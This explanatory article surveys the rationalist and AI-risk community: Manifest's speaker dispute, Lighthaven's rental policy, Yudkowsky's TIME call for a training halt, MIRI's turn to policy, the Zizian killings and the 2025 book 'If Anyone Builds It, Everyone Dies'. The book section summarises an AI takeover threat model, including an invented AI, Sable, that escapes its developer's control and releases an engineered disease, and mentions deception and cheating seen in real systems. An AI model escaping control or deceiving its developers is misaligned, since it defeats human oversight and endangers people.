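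Manifest began in 2023 as a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction market company Manifold, had the idea while wandering around Lighthaven during a meetup. He and two colleagues organised the second festival, held in June 2024. About 600 people attended, and tickets cost $499.

AI was a prominent topic at the 2024 festival but did not dominate it. At least nine of the 57 featured speakers worked mainly on AI or the arguments about its risks, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In one session, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, debated Brian Chau, who wanted faster development. Other sessions covered finance, philosophy, video games and politics, and there was wrestling in the park.

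Lighthaven may have made LessWrong's front page more varied for a time. In November 2025 Lightcone ran Inkhaven, a month in which 41 writers paid to stay on the campus and publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month, and their posts scored 50 points on average, against 28 for everyone else's. One reader who compared November's most popular posts with September's found that November's covered a much broader and more interesting range of subjects, though this was one person's impression of an unusual month.

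### The dispute over Manifest's speakers

On 16 June 2024 the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston that connected Lighthaven with FTX's money and with speakers it linked to eugenics and racism. According to Protos's summary of the charges, the guests at Manifest included Jonathan Anomaly, who had written a paper defending eugenics; Stephen Hsu, a physicist whom critics had accused of promoting scientific racism; and Chau, who reportedly had a history of racist and sexist comments online.

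Defenders of the festival focused on the article's mistakes. The Guardian had described Manifund as a prediction market run by Manifold, but Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) pointed out that it is an independent grant programme. On Twitter, Habryka listed four more errors, including the claim about FTX and the hotel. The Guardian made corrections, but its headline had presented the funding as fact when the estate had only alleged it. Protos noted that Habryka had not replied to the newspaper until after publication. Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the attention to errors let the community avoid the main charge, since the speakers had been at the festival.

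In *Why so many racists at Manifest*, Chen (2024) answered that charge. He had personally invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, and he stood by all of them. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to say and whom other attendees would enjoy hearing. He found some of the political writer Richard Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful, but thought better of Hanania's longer essays and of their dealings in person. Chen also argued that a prediction market needs people who disagree, and that meeting opponents in person reminds people that their opponents are human.

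A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank replied that he would normally have been keen to attend but stayed away because of such guests. He cited a remark by Hanania about black people and surveillance. He also misdescribed one of Hanania's essays and apologised when others corrected him, but he still did not want a provocateur in any community he belonged to. One of Hanania's defenders disliked much of what Hanania said about race, but valued him for defending prediction markets and animal welfare to a right-leaning audience. If the forecaster would attend only without Hanania, the defender preferred that the forecaster stay at home.

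A couple of months before Manifest, Chen and his fellow organisers had discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people, and he worried that reasonable people would stop coming. He responded by adding guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have done more of this. Attendees gave the festival an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but the survey left out everyone who stayed away, so it can't show whether inviting controversial guests did the festival more harm than good.

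People also disagreed about how common racist views were among the attendees, whom nobody surveyed. The anonymous review *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024) described talk of "demographics" as a coded way to bring up race, although the reviewer found the attendees extremely friendly and was interested in returning. One forum commenter guessed that more than 10% of attendees were at least curious about claims of inborn differences between racial groups. Habryka replied that he thought many such claims were bunk but would discuss them with anyone, and that a few objectionable people among 600 were weak evidence about an event that sold tickets to the public.

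### The event with Sam Altman

During the same argument in June 2024, Habryka said that Lightcone would rent Lighthaven to almost anyone who paid enough, and that a booking was not an endorsement. He expected that it might one day host retreats for teams working to make AI more capable at the leading AI companies. He wrote that there was basically no group whose actions he condemned more, but he still thought renting to them was right.

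Lighthaven later hosted an event at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin (2025) objected that November, in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, that donors had paid for a place that was supposed to help humanity survive. The venue's website said it was for events that improve humanity's long-term prospects. Samin had asked about the policy, and Habryka had answered that AI companies could even use Lighthaven to recruit people for capabilities work, perhaps at a higher price as a kind of tax. In a version retitled *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin wrote that some friends regretted their donations when they heard this.

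LessWrong users downvoted the post to −60, but this is weak evidence of what they thought of the Altman event, because Samin also accused Habryka of mishandling confidential information and criticised Lightcone's spending. Habryka had stated the rental policy publicly more than a year earlier, but in a forum comment that many donors would never have seen. Lightcone had a financial reason to keep the policy. Rent and other income covered almost 90% of Lighthaven's costs in 2025, so turning customers away would have left donors with more to pay.

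## The public campaign, the press and the 2025 book

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he wrote that six months was better than nothing but far too short, because making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more.

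He asked governments to halt all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for their own armed forces. They would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

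Opponents called this a demand for violence, and some took him to mean nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered over the next two days. The nuclear reading was wrong. He had written that the allies should go ahead even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still opposed using nuclear weapons first.

Whether Yudkowsky's proposal called for "violence" is harder to settle. He replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that he had been open about the force his proposal might require so that others could weigh it, and that people normally reserve the word for unlawful force. He also feared the accusation might encourage actual terrorism. Still, critics had some reason to see a strike on a non-signatory as an act of war, because a treaty usually binds only the countries that sign it. He conceded that such a strike would be extraordinary,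 and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who put the risk of disaster below 20% called it insane to risk a nuclear war by bombing Chinese data centres. Another thought that a risk of 10 to 20% could still justify a response on that scale. The answer depends on the risk of disaster, but also on how likely a strike is to start a war and how much danger it would remove.

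Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. But the article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and it came up at a White House press briefing.

### MIRI puts policy ahead of research

That reception helped end MIRI's long search for a new plan. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would probably prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better.

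Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it had thought possible. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the guests for their p(doom).

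Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to do so. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that regulators and AI companies needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years.

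Readers on LessWrong had other doubts. One thought a sudden conceptual advance might solve alignment, much as Einstein advanced physics by giving up the idea of absolute rest, and that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach. Another worried that if alignment appeared to improve over the next few years, people might stop believing anything MIRI told them about AI. A MIRI employee answered that he was comfortable relying on the claim that nobody would solve alignment in time, and that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he didn't believe it. The campaign therefore depends on the same technical judgement that Christiano disputed in 2022.

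In May 2024 MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its communications team grew from two people at the start of that year to about seven by the end of 2025, counting Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Portraits in the press

As these views spread, reporters became interested in the people who held them. In March 2024 the New Yorker ran a long feature on the Bay Area's "AI doomsayers". It introduced Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts, by describing her West Berkeley flat, which had air purifiers and a pantry of long-lasting food. It described Yudkowsky as having a fedora, "a petulant demeanor" and a p(doom) of 99%. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the article honest, balanced and funny. Paul Crowley, whom the article mentions, objected that it focused on the people rather than their ideas.

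In August 2025, The New York Times published a more critical article, *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025). It called Lighthaven a "temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence" and described its stained glass and its Bayes House, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician. The Nerd Reich, a critical newsletter, soon published a harsher article, *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*.

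Eight days after the Times article, the rationalist blogger ZMD interviewed its author, Cade Metz, on the record. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD complained that Metz had pushed the comparison with religion too hard for a news story, for example by calling the community's concerns about AI "near-religious". The complaint is partly fair, because the label can lead readers to dismiss the concerns without examining them. But the comparison has some basis, since rationalists hold an annual winter ceremony, the Secular Solstice, which borrows openly from religious services.

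### The Zizians

By then the community had also become known through a series of killings. Reporters use the name "Zizians" for a small circle around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. People in the circle do not use the name or accept that they have a leader. Six people died in four incidents, including two from the circle.

| Incident | Deaths | Criminal case |
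|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota. Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her while, by his account, several people were stabbing him | Prosecutors charged two associates with the attempted murder of Lind and with causing Borhanian's death. The trial is due in January 2027 |
| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle in June 2026 |
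| Vallejo, January 2025 | Curtis Lind, who was due to testify about the first attack | Prosecutors charged another associate with murder |
| Coventry, Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate, in a shootout at a traffic stop | Prosecutors charged the car's surviving occupant, who pleaded not guilty. They intend to seek the death penalty |

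The deaths are established, but much of the rest is allegation. Barmann (2026) reported in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering Her Parents* that the district attorney had no "smoking gun" against Michelle Zajko and believed she had not acted alone. Zajko had denied the killings in an open letter a year earlier and accused newspapers of "flagrantly lying" about her friends. LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun prosecution in Maryland, according to Fenton (2026) in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

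LaSota had broken with the community years before the deaths. She accused MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animal welfare. The center stopped inviting her to its events after its staff raised concerns about her behaviour. In November 2019, police arrested her, Borhanian and two others during a protest against a rationalist event in Sonoma County, VTDigger reported.

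LaSota's ideas nevertheless came partly from her former community. Yudkowsky had developed a theory of decision-making in which an agent chooses as if its choice determines what every accurate copy or prediction of it will do. On that view, it can be rational to refuse blackmail even when refusing harms the agent, because people make fewer threats against someone known to refuse. LaSota's circle treated this as a reason never to back down from a confrontation. It added strict veganism and a theory that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting interests.

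AI explains much less of the violence than some headlines suggest. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, wrote that the group had "one shared mission", to thwart AI. But the incidents involved a landlord seeking unpaid rent, the parents of one associate, a witness and a traffic stop. The man accused of killing Lind dictated a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he said he was no longer a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that criminals should not gain an audience through their crimes.

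### Is it a doomsday cult?

Critics have a serious case even without the killings. Many rationalists believe that the world may soon end and that a few people who reason unusually well might prevent it. One man wrote the founding texts, and in 2022 some researchers kept their disagreements with him private until Christiano published his. Many members live near one another in Berkeley, work for organisations funded by the same few donors, and marry or befriend people who share the belief. The disaster they predict would leave nobody to record it, so each year of survival does little to refute them. Believing that everyone is about to die can also make almost any act seem proportionate.

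The philosopher Émile Torres says the community also has a promised heaven. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres treats people who fear superintelligence and people who want to speed it up as rival believers in one futuristic faith. The article opens with an April 2026 attack in which a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticises the same hopes. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that the book begins with Yudkowsky, whose ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality.

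Rationalists have produced some of the most searching analysis. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. In a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan asked why the community had produced several small, damaging groups. Brennan thought the Sequences implicitly promised readers an art of thinking that would make them brilliant and let them shape the future. In Brennan's view, the promise was false, and people who had come for it were vulnerable to anyone who claimed to have the real art.

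Several facts count against the wider charge. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, also warn of extinction, and neither came out of LessWrong. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" had rejected extreme and unethical acts. The forum's users disagreed widely in the 2023 survey, and most were far more hopeful than Yudkowsky. None of this rules out strong social pressure inside particular houses and organisations, where Brennan said the harm occurred.

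### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

MIRI's largest attempt to reach the public was a book. Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, on 16 September 2025. The title is close to a literal statement of its thesis: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The argument restates much of "AGI Ruin" for people who have never read LessWrong:

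1. Companies grow modern AI systems and do not design them piece by piece. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody understands the billions of numbers it produces.
2. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks gives it something that works like wants, because pursuing a goal past obstacles is how difficult tasks get done.
3. These wants will differ from what the developers intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that have none.
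4. Very few possible goals are best served by keeping humans alive and free. A superintelligence would take the resources people need, without having to hate them.
5. It would win any conflict, by means people might not even recognise beforehand.
6. Developers would therefore have to get its goals right on the first critical attempt.

The middle of the book illustrates this with an invented AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, gathers money and human helpers online, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one possible scenario, since they claim to know how such a conflict would end but not how it would unfold.

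They demand an international ban. Nobody could keep more than a set number of chips outside international monitoring, and they suggest a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. As in the TIME article, states would use force to uphold the ban if nothing else worked. MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty alongside the book.

The book's call for governments to stop AI developers is a larger change from 2022 than its friendlier style. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky had wanted the first successful developer to stop all the others with a "pivotal act". "Death With Dignity" had told readers not to get their hopes up, whereas the book calls the situation "not hopeless" and asks ordinary readers and officials to act. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee acknowledged that some people found Yudkowsky's other writing arrogant and promised that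 the book was measured and did not condescend.

### Reviews and replies

The book's endorsers were unusually varied and included Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In an endorsement on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the book "sober but highly readable".

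Reviewers were more divided. Jacob Aron of New Scientist called the arguments "superficially appealing but fatally flawed", as quoted on the forecasting page *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list in 2025?*. Stephen Marche, reviewing the book in the New York Times, was also unpersuaded. A contributor to the forecasting page thought Marche's opinion mattered little in itself but suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares would struggle with more influential sceptics.

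Clara Collier, editor of Asterisk, a magazine with strong links to effective altruism, made a more detailed criticism. She found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with examples that did not quite make sense. Her main complaint was that Yudkowsky had kept the same conclusions even though the technology had changed completely. He had formed his views when he expected people to write AI by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks would get far. She added that training AI on human writing might help, because such text carries human values and ways of thinking.

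A MIRI employee, who stressed that he could not speak authoritatively for Yudkowsky, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the design of the system had never been central to Yudkowsky's argument. He said Yudkowsky had always argued that any system able to do what people most want from AI would be extremely hard to make safe, and even harder if nobody understood it. On the point about human text, he referred readers to the book's online supplement, where the authors argue that a system trained to predict people need not come to resemble them, just as an actor can learn to imitate drunks without getting drunk.

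Another forum user thought the employee had quietly retreated to a weaker claim. "Hard to make safe" is compatible with an AI that gains power over humanity but makes a deal with it, or one with no goals of its own, while the book predicts that everyone dies. The employee denied any retreat and pointed out that deception and cheating, which MIRI had long predicted, were now appearing in real systems. That evidence has some weight, but citing it is hard to reconcile with his first answer. If the argument holds whatever the technology, the behaviour of today's models should be only weak evidence for or against it.

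### What the book achieved

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and according to Apple Books, the New Yorker and the Guardian named it among the best books of 2025. Supporters had urged one another to preorder copies, so the ranking partly reflects an existing following. But the newspaper requires sales to be spread across the country and several retailers, which makes it difficult for one city's enthusiasts to put a book on the list.

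The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, but sales were not MIRI's goal. In December 2025 MIRI reported that interviews with the authors had drawn millions of views, that news coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Bourgon had also just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. These are MIRI's own impressions, gathered while it was fundraising, and it acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect with confidence. It planned to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

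MIRI's first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, almost half of it from a Survival and Flourishing Fund matching grant, though about 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz's foundation had stopped funding Lightcone little more than a year before. With his gift, MIRI had about three times its previous reserves to spend on the campaign.
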